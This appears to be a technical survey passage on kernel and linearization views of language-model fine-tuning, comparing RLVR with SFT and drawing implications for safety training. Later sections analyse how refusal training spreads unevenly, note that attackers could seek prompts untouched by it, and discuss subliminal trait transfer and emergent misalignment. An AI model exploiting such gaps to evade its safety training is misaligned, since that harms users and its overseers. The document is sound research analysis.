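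Removing a training example and retraining the model can give a misleading measure of how much the example contributed to the fine-tuned model's predictions. If the dataset contains a near-copy, removing the example changes almost nothing, however useful that example is. The estimated effect can also change sign when the rest of the dataset is slightly different.

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* uses the Shapley value instead, a measure from game theory. It averages the change in test accuracy from adding the example to other training sets of every possible size. Computing it exactly would take a training run for each subset of the data, which is why the method, called FreeShap, substitutes kernel regression:

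1. Compute the tangent kernel once for all training and test examples.
2. Put the training examples in a random order and add them one at a time.
3. After each addition, solve the kernel regression for the examples added so far and credit the newest one with the change in accuracy.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

FreeShap uses the language model only in its first step, because the kernel for any subset of the training examples is made up of rows and columns from the full kernel matrix. With 1,000 training examples and 100 random orderings, it solves 100,000 regressions instead of fine-tuning the model 100,000 times.

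For training examples S with labels Y, the regression predicts k(x, S) K⁻¹ Y. This formula omits the pretrained model's output, which Malladi and colleagues added for prompted tasks. FreeShap therefore measures how much each example helps a predictor that starts from zero, while fine-tuning starts from a model that may already get most answers right. An example could receive a high score for helping to predict answers the pretrained model already gets right, even though fine-tuning on it changes very little.

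The scores describe fine-tuning only if adding an example also changes the kernel's accuracy in about the same way as it changes the fine-tuned model's. Two methods can both reach 86% on AG News and still rely on different training examples.

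## Reinforcement learning compared with supervised training on reasoning

Most models in the experiments described so far gave short answers, whereas a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Developers train reasoning models mainly by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), often on worked solutions written by a stronger model, or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). GRPO, the most common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

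Reasoning models trained with RLVR seem to stay much closer to their linearizations than those trained with SFT. However, most of the evidence comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways, such as how far their weights moved.

### Linearizing released models

Nguyen and colleagues tested the linearization claim directly on publicly released reasoning models. They linearized each model around its starting weights, then compared the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of the linearization at the same weights. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ.

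| Fine-tuned model | Training | Starting model | Weights unchanged | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.8% | 12.73 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.5% | 17.95 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RLVR, math | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.8% | 0.06 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RLVR, code | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.5% | 0.125 |
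| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, math | Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.9% | 0.042 |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR, math | Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 0.052 |

The linearization fails completely for the two SFT models. These models choose from about 152,000 tokens, and a uniform guess over them has a divergence of at most 11.9 from any distribution. If the figures are averages per token, as the formula suggests, both linearized SFT models predict worse than a uniform guess.

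The small RLVR figures are harder to interpret without knowing how far training moved the predictions. If the starting model's divergence from the fine-tuned model was also about 0.05, the linearization did no better than predicting no change. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this baseline, but *SRFT* (2025) gives reason to think it is small. The paper compares SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and finds that reinforcement learning left most token probabilities almost unchanged, while SFT altered them throughout the response.

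Nguyen and colleagues also compared each token's log-probability under the linearized and fine-tuned models. The two correlated closely after RLVR, but hardly at all after SFT. The same problem applies here, because an unchanged starting model would probably also correlate closely with the RLVR model.

### Feature drift and the tangent kernel

To see whether the models' internal representations had changed, Nguyen and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after training. They used two measures:

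- The mean principal angle compares the main directions in which the activations vary. It is 0 if training leaves the space spanned by these directions unchanged, and π/2 if the new space is orthogonal to the old one.
- Spectrum drift is the relative change in the activations' singular values, which measure how strongly they vary in each direction.

Both measures were considerably smaller after RLVR than after SFT. But the tangent kernel can change even when activations don't. In the two-weight model abx, the hidden activation is bx, so moving only a from 2 to 4 leaves every activation the same but increases the tangent kernel at x = 1 from 4.25 to 16.25.

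Nguyen and colleagues computed the tangent kernel using 256 samples and the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (the layers that process each token separately, between the attention layers). They divided the size of each kernel entry's change by the entry's original size. These relative changes clustered tightly around zero after RLVR but were much larger and more spread out after SFT.

This is the most direct evidence for the fixed-kernel claim in RLVR. It shows the whole distribution of changes, which is more informative than comparing an average with a lenient threshold. But it covers one model, leaves out the attention layers, and comes from single training runs.

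### Whether the comparison is fair

Only Qwen3-8B-Base appears in the table with both kinds of training. Its divergence is 17.95 after SFT and 0.042 after RLVR, but the SFT data included code as well as math, and the two models come from separate projects with their own training settings. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning with SFT, so they may have needed only small corrections, which would make linear training more likely.

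The appendix gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and other settings for Nguyen and colleagues' own RLVR runs, but it describes no SFT run with the same starting model, data and learning rate. The kernel measurements may therefore have the same problem as the comparison of released models.

The SFT divergences are about 210 to 430 times the corresponding RLVR ones, and the distance that the weights moved could explain the whole difference. The error of a linearization grows with the square of that distance. The KL divergence grows with the square of the error when the error is small, and roughly in proportion to it when the error is large. If the weights moved in equally curved directions, SFT would have to move them between 4 and 21 times as far to produce this gap. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that SFT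 and distillation changed the weights by one to two orders of magnitude more than reinforcement learning did.

A larger learning rate is probably only part of the reason SFT changes weights more than RL does. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compares the two methods at the same learning rate, with the same amount of data and one pass over it, and still finds much larger weight changes under SFT.

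The source of the training data may matter more. For each token in an answer, the loss pushes the model's scores in the direction e − π, where e is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and π is the list of the model's probabilities. If the token is sampled from the model, this push averages to zero, so RLVR has a systematic effect only where the reward depends on which token the model chose. In SFT, the answers come from another writer, and the push averages to the difference between that writer's token probabilities and the model's. This difference can be large at any token, including ones that don't affect whether the answer is correct.

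Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* by counting changed weights. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They also saw sparse changes after SFT on the model's own successful answers, and after methods that learn from a fixed set of preferred answers. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data that resemble what the model already writes. Clipping large gradients or penalizing divergence from the starting model had little effect on sparsity.

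Sparsity is a poor substitute for measuring linearity, though. Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT kept more of its weights unchanged than DeepScaleR or DeepCoder did, yet it has the largest divergence in the table. Part of the sparsity also comes from rounding. In bfloat16, the number format of the models Mukherjee and colleagues studied, a weight near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam needs about 60 steps in the same direction before the rounded weight changes.

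In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a better-controlled comparison, although they measured forgetting rather than linearity. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO and with SFT on the same prompts, using dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, GRPO preserved the model's other abilities much better. In a small image experiment, they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the SFT model matched the RL model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model's predictions achieved an even better trade-off.

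The outputs a model learns to produce seem to matter more than whether it learns from rewards. This may also be true for linearity, but none of these studies has measured linearity in matched runs. A fairer test would use SFT to train a model on its own correct solutions, then compare the trained model's linearization error with that of an RLVR model whose weights have moved equally far.

### Why earlier studies found SFT nearly linear

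Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that SFT is already close to linear, which seems to conflict with divergences of 12.7 and 17.9. But the few-shot classification experiments with RoBERTa required one-word answers, and even there the linearization recovered less than half of the improvement on several tasks.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added their distance penalty to "induce lazy training", so their theory does not predict that ordinary SFT on thousands of long solutions will stay linear.

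These experiments all use supervised fine-tuning, but they require very different changes to the model. Choosing "great" over "terrible" may take a small correction, while learning to write long solutions in another model's style changes the predictions at many tokens. The results are compatible if linearity depends on the size of the change. In that case, SFT might also stay linear while teaching a model to reason if its training data were closer to what the model already writes.

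### Longer training on hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues argue that RLVR is better at improving familiar skills than at teaching new ones, because kernel regression is slow to learn what the pretrained features represent only weakly.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, pretraining a network on data in which some digits were much more common than others. The more uneven the data, the longer later RLVR took to learn the rare digits. The starting kernel matrix K also matched the rare digits' labels less well, as measured by

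yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where y is the vector of labels. This number is large when the labels follow patterns with large eigenvalues. The result agrees with the theory, but a network that rarely guesses a digit also rarely earns a reward for it, and this alone would slow learning.

For language models, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. They discarded the problems that the trained model never solved, sorted the rest by how often it solved them, and trained new models on separate groups. Models clearly improved when trained on easy problems but improved little when trained on hard ones. The table shows how many test problems each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

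| Training for 512 steps | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems roughly preserved the range of problems the model could solve, while the other two kinds of training reduced it. The improvements over the untrained model were tiny, and 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on hard problems lowered the OlympiadBench figure from 61.0% to 57.8%, while training on all problems lowered it to 50.4%.

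When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model forgot how to solve some easier problems, and the share of all problems it solved in 128 attempts fell. But it solved a steadily rising share of the problems that the starting model had never solved. They conclude that leaving the linear regime lets the model learn new skills but makes it lose old ones.

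The breakdown coincided with these changes in ability, but this doesn't show that it caused them. Kernel regression can also cause forgetting, because it changes the output on every input that resembles the training examples, even if the old output was correct. To test whether the new solutions needed feature learning, one could check whether the linearized model at the same weights also produces them.

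Another, simpler explanation for slow progress on hard problems is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because all the attempts then have the same reward. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem, so a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives no training signal in 85% of cases. They found smaller gradients on harder problems, which fits this explanation at least as well as one based on fixed features.

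### Straight paths in training time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, study a different kind of linearity. They saved models at many points during training, fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the number of training steps, and measured the fit by R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. They left out weights that never changed.

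They also did this for the log-probabilities of individual tokens. The starting model wrote solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and they measured how probable the tokens in those solutions were under each later model. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Tokens whose probabilities changed most tended to change more linearly.

The 13 settings were 12 RLVR runs, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one SFT run. The median R² in the RLVR runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for tokens. In the SFT run, it was 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens.

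The SFT run is again a poor match for the RLVR runs. It used a different model and simpler mathematics problems, and its learning rate of 10⁻³ was 100 to 1,000 times the rates in the RLVR runs that used the same optimizer. A straight line fitted over time to a random walk with no trend has an average R² of about 0.44, so the RLVR weights clearly look more linear than a random walk, but the SFT weights do not.

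A straight path in time means that the weights move at a constant speed in a fixed direction:

θₜ ≈ θ₀ + tv.

Kernel behavior instead concerns how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Either can happen without the other.

A low R² for a straight line fitted to a weight's path over training time is compatible with perfect kernel regression. For example, a model that is exactly linear in its weights can be trained by gradient descent in small steps to fit a single example. Its error shrinks exponentially, so its weights move quickly at first and then level off. Once 99% of the error is gone, the straight-line fit has an R² of 0.76. If training runs two and a half times as long, R² falls to 0.43, the same as the median for SFT.

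The opposite case occurs in the two-weight model abx when a starts at 2, b starts at 0.5, and both rise by 1 at constant speed. Both weights follow straight paths, and the output at x = 1 rises from 1 to 4.5 along a path that a straight line fits with an R² of 0.995. But the model linearized at its starting weights outputs only 3.5, so it misses 29% of the change.

Wang and colleagues also made a measurement that is more relevant to the linearization claim. A layer multiplies its weights by its input, and both change during training, so the change in its output includes a second-order term, the product of the two changes. Terms like this make the linearization of abx inaccurate. In a representative layer, the second-order term was small compared with the first-order terms. But small errors in individual layers can add up, so we would still need to measure the error for the whole network.

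### Noisy rewards as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the rewards. RLVR gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer is correct, so a good step gets a negative signal if a later mistake spoils the answer, and a bad step gets a positive one if the model recovers. Over many attempts, they argue, these errors drown out rare patterns, while frequent patterns add up to a steady push in one direction.

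They support this with a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the model's current success rate, and let σ = √(p(1 − p)). Let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of a successful attempt, taken at the starting weights. If g is the GRPO gradient and δ = θ − θ₀, then

‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (‖K_S‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖/σ + 2CL‖δ‖²/σ.

K_S measures how much the gradients differ among successful attempts, and κ is the most that any attempt's gradient can change per unit of weight change. L is the largest gradient at the start, and C depends on the curvature. The right-hand side is zero at the starting weights, so training starts out moving exactly along v, and it keeps nearly the same direction while the right-hand side stays small. Its speed doesn't change drastically either, because p/σ stays between 0.5 and 2 when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

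The theorem assumes that κ times the largest distance the weights move is far below 1, which amounts to assuming nearly fixed features. Wang and colleagues justify this assumption partly by citing Malladi and colleagues' results on classification. The theorem can explain why training with fixed features follows a straight path, but the straight path isn't evidence that the features are fixed.

It also doesn't show that noise is the cause, because its proof uses the average gradient over all possible attempts and its bound has no term for the amount of noise in the training signal.

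Wang and colleagues' experiments on noise are more relevant. They added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the sign of the loss, either for single tokens or for whole answers. The median R² of the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58 with token-level noise and to 0.57 with answer-level noise. As token-level noise increased, R² first rose and then fell.

Noise therefore seems to straighten the path, but even the higher figure closes only about half the gap to the least linear RLVR run. Reversing signs also weakens the average training signal, which slows learning. A slower run covers less of the curve along which the error levels off, so its path would look straighter even if noise had no other effect.

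Wang and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **Small weight changes.** Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ made training less stable, but the median stayed at 0.84.
- **The optimizer.** Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent gave a median of 0.81.
- **Earlier SFT.** RLVR on Qwen3-8B without a preceding SFT stage gave a median of 0.87.

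The tests of the optimizer and earlier SFT are fairly convincing. The evidence against small weight changes as the explanation is weaker, because even the highest RLVR learning rate was a hundredth of the SFT one. We can also infer little from a 5% change in some weights about how far the model's outputs moved relative to its curvature. These tests concern how straight the path is over time, so small updates could still be the main reason RLVR models stay close to their linearizations.

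### Extrapolating a training run

If the weights move along a straight line, one can predict a later model from two earlier ones by extending the line between them. Wang and colleagues did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using its starting weights and those from step 300. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was highest for the model predicted at about step 900, then declined for later predictions as errors in the estimated direction grew.

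They got better results by alternating between training and extrapolation. With 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated steps per cycle, the model exceeded 38% accuracy after 180 actual training steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary RLVR, a reported speedup of 6.1 times. With 100 steps of each kind per cycle, they report a speedup of 1.6 times in reaching 40% accuracy.

Weight extrapolation does not require the model to be linear in its weights, because it runs the full nonlinear network at the predicted weights. Extrapolating outputs comes closer to testing that linearity. Wang and colleagues extended the change in each token's score between two checkpoints and averaged 46.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for standard RLVR. They suggest that extrapolation avoids the instability of late training.

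If a model's outputs were exactly linear in its weights along the line through two checkpoints, extrapolating the weights or the outputs by the same amount would give identical predictions. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods as baselines for its own method, RELEX. All three used the first 15% to 20% of a 500-step RLVR run. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

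| Model | Before RLVR | Output extrapolation | Weight extrapolation | RELEX | Full RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 64.9% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 81.8% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

Output extrapolation scores 3.6 to 5.5 points below weight extrapolation. If the two methods used the same checkpoints and extrapolated equally far, the difference must come from curvature in the model. RLVR models may therefore be close to, but not exactly, linear over all or part of the distance a normal training run covers.

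For each weight matrix, RELEX finds the direction in which the weights moved most during early training, fits a line to the distance moved in that direction, and extends the line. It ignores all other movement, which Wei and colleagues regard as mostly noise. Keeping five or ten directions instead of one slightly lowered accuracy.

Earlier, Cai and colleagues had kept only one direction of each weight matrix's change during reinforcement learning, the largest component, and rescaled it to the size of the full change. This recovered 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average, but it did not work for SFT or distillation. The result is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' report that the changes from reinforcement learning have nearly full rank, because rank also counts components that are too small to matter.

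Some of the statistics that Wei and colleagues present are less remarkable because a random walk would produce similar ones. For most matrices, the distance along the main direction fits a straight line with an R² above 0.98. In one matrix they examined closely, this direction accounts for 81% of the movement within the top five directions. If a large matrix took a random walk with no preferred direction, the distance along its main direction would still fit a line with an R² of 0.96, and that direction would account for about 84% of the movement within the top five.

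The successful extrapolation is much stronger evidence, because extending a random walk would probably not improve a model. But when RELEX extrapolated from the first 50 steps of training, the predicted Qwen3-8B model had an accuracy of 84.7% at step 500 and only 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the starting model. Observing more steps before extrapolating improved the 8B prediction at step 1,000, but made the predictions for the 4B model worse.

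Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found more evidence against straight paths. They extrapolated a straight line from the first 10 saved models of each run to predict the main component of the weight changes in the next five. For more than half of the parameters, R² was below zero, which means that the line predicted worse than the average of the later values would have. This is a stricter test than fitting a line to a path already observed, especially over a short period in which noise can exceed the trend. Their nonlinear predictor reduced the computation needed for RLVR by about 37.5%.

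### Kernel analysis without a fixed kernel

We can also use the tangent kernel to study reinforcement learning without assuming that the kernel stays fixed. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, recomputes it at every step. The first-order approximation then only has to hold within each step, so the features can change a great deal over the whole run.

As in the earlier analysis of linear probing, the kernel splits into a part that depends on the last layer's activations and a part that depends on the gradients of the layers below. Tomihari found that the activations of different inputs often point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B.

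Suppose the inner products of these activations are never negative. When an answer earns a positive reward, the activation part of the kernel then raises the log-probability of each sampled token at least as much as that of any other token, even in unrelated contexts. Tomihari argues that this makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write, which would help explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

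The argument is incomplete because it considers only one rewarded answer at a time. If every answer received the same positive reward, the expected update would be zero, because the push e − π averages to zero over tokens sampled from the model. Confidence can rise on average only if the rewards favor tokens the model already prefers, or if random variation between samples has a lasting effect.

In Tomihari's experiments, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer fell steadily over training. These experiments used Pythia-2.8B and a learned reward model to score responses, so they were not RLVR. Its scores may favor different tokens than an automatic check of a mathematical answer does.

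Tomihari also tried training the output layer alone before training the whole model with reinforcement learning. This sped up the reinforcement learning, as the kernel analysis had suggested, but it worked differently from linear probing before SFT. The output layer's norm hardly changed, and the activations changed about as much as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the benefit can't come from a larger output layer making the model behave more like a kernel method.

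## What kernel-like fine-tuning would mean for safety training

Safety training is fine-tuning that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and behave well under pressure. Developers use the same methods as they do to train other skills: SFT, training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning. If these methods behave like kernel regression, the kernel formula constrains how safety training generalizes to situations outside the training data. The consequences below are inferences from the formula, and the experiments described after them are only indirect tests.

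### How a refusal spreads

Let f(x; θ) be the model's score for refusing prompt x minus its score for complying, so that the model refuses when f is positive. Under a fixed kernel, the score after safety training is

f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training prompts. Take an invented example in which the pretrained model complies with a request for bomb-making instructions, with a score of −2, and training on this one prompt raises the score to 2. If the prompt's similarity to itself is 1, its coefficient α is 4, and every other score rises by 4 times that prompt's similarity to the request.

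| Prompt | Similarity | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Same request, reworded | 0.9 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Same request inside an automated task | 0.3 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Harmless question about defusing bombs | 0.8 | −3 | 0.2 |

The model now refuses the reworded request but still complies when the request appears in an automated task. It also refuses the harmless question, an error researchers call over-refusal.

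Pretraining fixed the similarities, but developers still choose the training examples. Suppose they add the harmless question, with its original score of −3 as the target. The coefficients become 11.1 for the bomb request and −8.9 for the harmless question. The effect on the automated task depends on how similar that task is to the harmless question. If the similarity is 0.1, the task's score rises to 0.4 and the model refuses. If it is 0.3, the score falls to −1.3, lower than before the developers added the example.

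The kernel matrix for these two training prompts has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for moving both scores in the same direction and 0.2 for moving them in opposite directions. The model therefore learns to refuse both prompts nine times as fast as it learns to tell them apart. A short training run also raises the harmless question's score, and only longer training brings it back down.

### Outputs, activations and tangent features

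Saying that safety training changes what a model represents could mean that it changes the model's outputs, its activations or its tangent features. A fixed kernel limits each of these changes differently.

As explained earlier, training can still produce almost any outputs on the training prompts, while the similarities determine the change on other prompts.

Activations, the numbers that pass between layers, can change only a little relative to their size. As in the derivation for LoRA, a layer with input z has tangent features d zᵀ, where d is the output's gradient at that layer. If these features stay nearly fixed in every layer, z must too, apart from a rescaling that d could cancel. But a small relative change in an activation can still change the output substantially. If an activation moves from (100, 0) to (100, 1) and the next layer outputs 5 times the second number, the output rises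 from 0 to 5, although the activation has changed by only 1%. A probe that reads the second number would easily detect the difference.

The tangent features stay almost the same, so safety training doesn't replace the pretrained model's ways of telling inputs apart. If someone later retrains an exactly linear model on the same prompts, with the pretrained scores as targets, gradient descent removes the whole weight change and restores the pretrained behavior on every prompt. Retraining on one prompt also affects other prompts, through the same similarities that spread the safety training. In the example with a single training prompt, returning the bomb request's score to −2 also lowers the reworded request's score from 1.6 to −2.

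The same argument applies to any skill a model learns with a fixed kernel, and kernel-like safety training can still change outputs a great deal. If pretraining has already produced strong features for harmfulness, a few examples might be enough to change behavior across many topics and languages. Feature learning doesn't guarantee durability either, since it can produce features that work only on the training data, and later training can change them.

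If fine-tuning behaves like regression with a fixed kernel, safety training would cover prompts unevenly. A prompt with no similarity under the kernel to any training example would keep its pretrained response, and an attacker could search for such prompts. How many exist depends on the particular model's kernel and can't be determined from theory alone.

### Following the influence of one training step

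Tomihari avoided assuming a fixed kernel by recomputing it at every step of reinforcement learning. In a similar analysis of SFT and preference tuning, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, calculate how one gradient step on an example xᵤ changes the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens after another input x:

Δ log π(x) = −η A(x) K(x, xᵤ) G(xᵤ) + O(η²).

The three factors have separate roles:

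- G(xᵤ) is the output derivative, which for SFT is π − e, with π for the model's probabilities and e for the correct token, as before.
- K(x, xᵤ) is the tangent kernel at the current weights, with one entry for each pair of token scores.
- A(x) = I − 1πᵀ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which must keep the probabilities adding up to 1.

For a longer answer, they treat the prompt and the answer so far as the input for each token, then add up the effects of all the training tokens. Their analysis assumes only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They think a completely fixed kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models.

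"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" tested its account on six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. The training data came from two preference datasets, one of which, Anthropic-HH, contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. During training on 5,000 examples, the paper tracked the probability the models assigned to many kinds of answers, including rephrasings, answers to other questions and scrambled words.

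During SFT, the correct answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings and even unrelated English sentences at first became slightly more likely too, then less likely, while scrambled words became less likely throughout. Ren and Sutherland argue that the kernel also raises the probability of similar text, but that this effect weakens as the errors shrink. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the growing probability of the correct answer then lowers the rest.

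Ren and Sutherland found that, during fine-tuning, the model assigned increasing probability to answers from other training examples, even when those answers didn't fit the question. They suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, because the model may reuse a phrase or fact from an unrelated example. In safety training, a similar effect could make a model give a stock refusal to a question that doesn't call for one, although they didn't test this.

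*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition by treating many other fine-tuning methods as variations of SFT. These methods differ mainly in the source of the training answers and in the weight and sign given to each example or token. Ren and Sutherland's own analysis does not directly cover the usual forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### How preference tuning can make good answers less likely

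Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so it can succeed even if both become less likely. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, both answers became less likely, and so did every other kind of answer they had prepared.

They attribute much of this to a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down an unlikely answer. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and training pushes down the 1% token. If the four scores can move independently, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The step raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely token gains most and the 15% token loses almost half its probability. If the step instead pushes down the 80% token,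 the 15% token rises to 20%.

The rejected answers in a fixed dataset usually come from people or other models, so the model being trained often assigns them low probability. To see where DPO moved probability, Ren and Sutherland tracked the model's most likely token at each position. Their total log-probability per answer rose on average from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens need not form a good answer, and the researchers suggest this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

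Squeezing can't be the whole explanation, though, because DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. As long as the two answers share the same preceding text, the upward push on the scores, e₊ − π, and the downward push, −(e₋ − π), add up to e₊ − e₋, so the π terms that cause squeezing cancel. If the scores move independently, the preferred token must then become more likely, and squeezing can start only after the answers diverge. With a real kernel, raising one token's score also changes the scores of related tokens, so the preferred token can become less likely even before the answers diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that differences between the kernel terms matter and leave a detailed analysis to later research.

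Razin and colleagues (2025) also study this fall in probability, which they call likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They scored training pairs to find those that contribute most to it, and removing those pairs reduced it. They recommend using pairs with clearly distinct preferences.

Ren and Sutherland tried a different remedy. Before DPO, they used SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained the usual way 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had rated the new model slightly worse. The improvement supports their account of DPO, but it is little evidence either way on whether the kernel stays fixed, because squeezing follows from how the model converts scores into probabilities.

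Their check on the kernel was also indirect. In a small network for recognizing digits, they computed the kernel and found that its size changed a lot during training, while the ranking of which digits influenced one another stayed fairly stable. For language models, they tracked a lower bound on the kernel's size, calculated from changes in log-probability. That bound was relatively stable, but a kernel can change considerably even if the bound doesn't.

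### Traits that spread through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a more surprising kind of spread, called subliminal learning. Researchers prompt a teacher model to display a trait, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked about its favorite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the experiment in 2025, found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later found it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

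A first-order calculation can explain a simpler version, in which the teacher's weights are θ₀ + τ for some small change τ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on inputs xᵢ, with squared loss. To first order, the teacher's output on xᵢ differs from the student's by φ(xᵢ) · τ, so the student's first weight change is

δ = η Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) · τ) φ(xᵢ).

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

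τ · δ = η Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) · τ)²,

which is never negative. If τ came from a small gradient step that lowered some loss, such as a loss for not liking cats, the student's step can't raise that loss to first order, and usually lowers it. The xᵢ can be about anything. The two models do need the same starting weights, because otherwise the student's tangent features would differ from the teacher's and the sum of squares would disappear.

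Knowing the sign of the effect isn't enough to know its size. Suppose a question about cats has tangent features (1, 0) and the teacher's change is also (1, 0), which raises its cat score by 1. Two number prompts have features (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), so the teacher's outputs on both rise by 0.1. A student that matches only one of these outputs acquires about 1% of the teacher's preference for cats. A student that matches both has to make the full change (1, 0), so it acquires the whole preference. It learns this slowly, because the kernel's eigenvalue is 0.02 for raising both number outputs together, compared with 2 for moving them in opposite directions. With enough training, weak traces of a trait in many examples can therefore add up.

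This calculation only partly matches the experiment with cats. That teacher has a special prompt rather than different weights, so the argument also requires the prompt to act roughly like a small weight change. The student sees sampled numbers, not the teacher's full output probabilities, and takes many training steps. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. The first-order argument applies to full fine-tuning as well, so if the effect depends on LoRA, something the argument omits must determine whether the effect is large enough to notice.

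Removing every mention of a harmful trait from the training data may therefore not stop that trait from spreading, especially if a closely related model generated the data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why some questions are affected more than others. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA, then had other language models rate the answers for harmlessness and alignment.

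They first tested whether a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning predict its scores afterward. They described each test prompt by how strongly its activations pointed along 150 randomly chosen activations, then fitted a linear model to the scores. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Activations from both the pretrained model and the safety-trained model were informative.

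This would be expected under a fixed kernel, in which the starting features determine how strongly each prompt responds to training. But the predictions came from a linear model trained on the scores that other questions received after fine-tuning, not from the kernel. The linear model may have learned, for example, that questions about weapons get lower scores than questions about recipes, which would be true under almost any theory.

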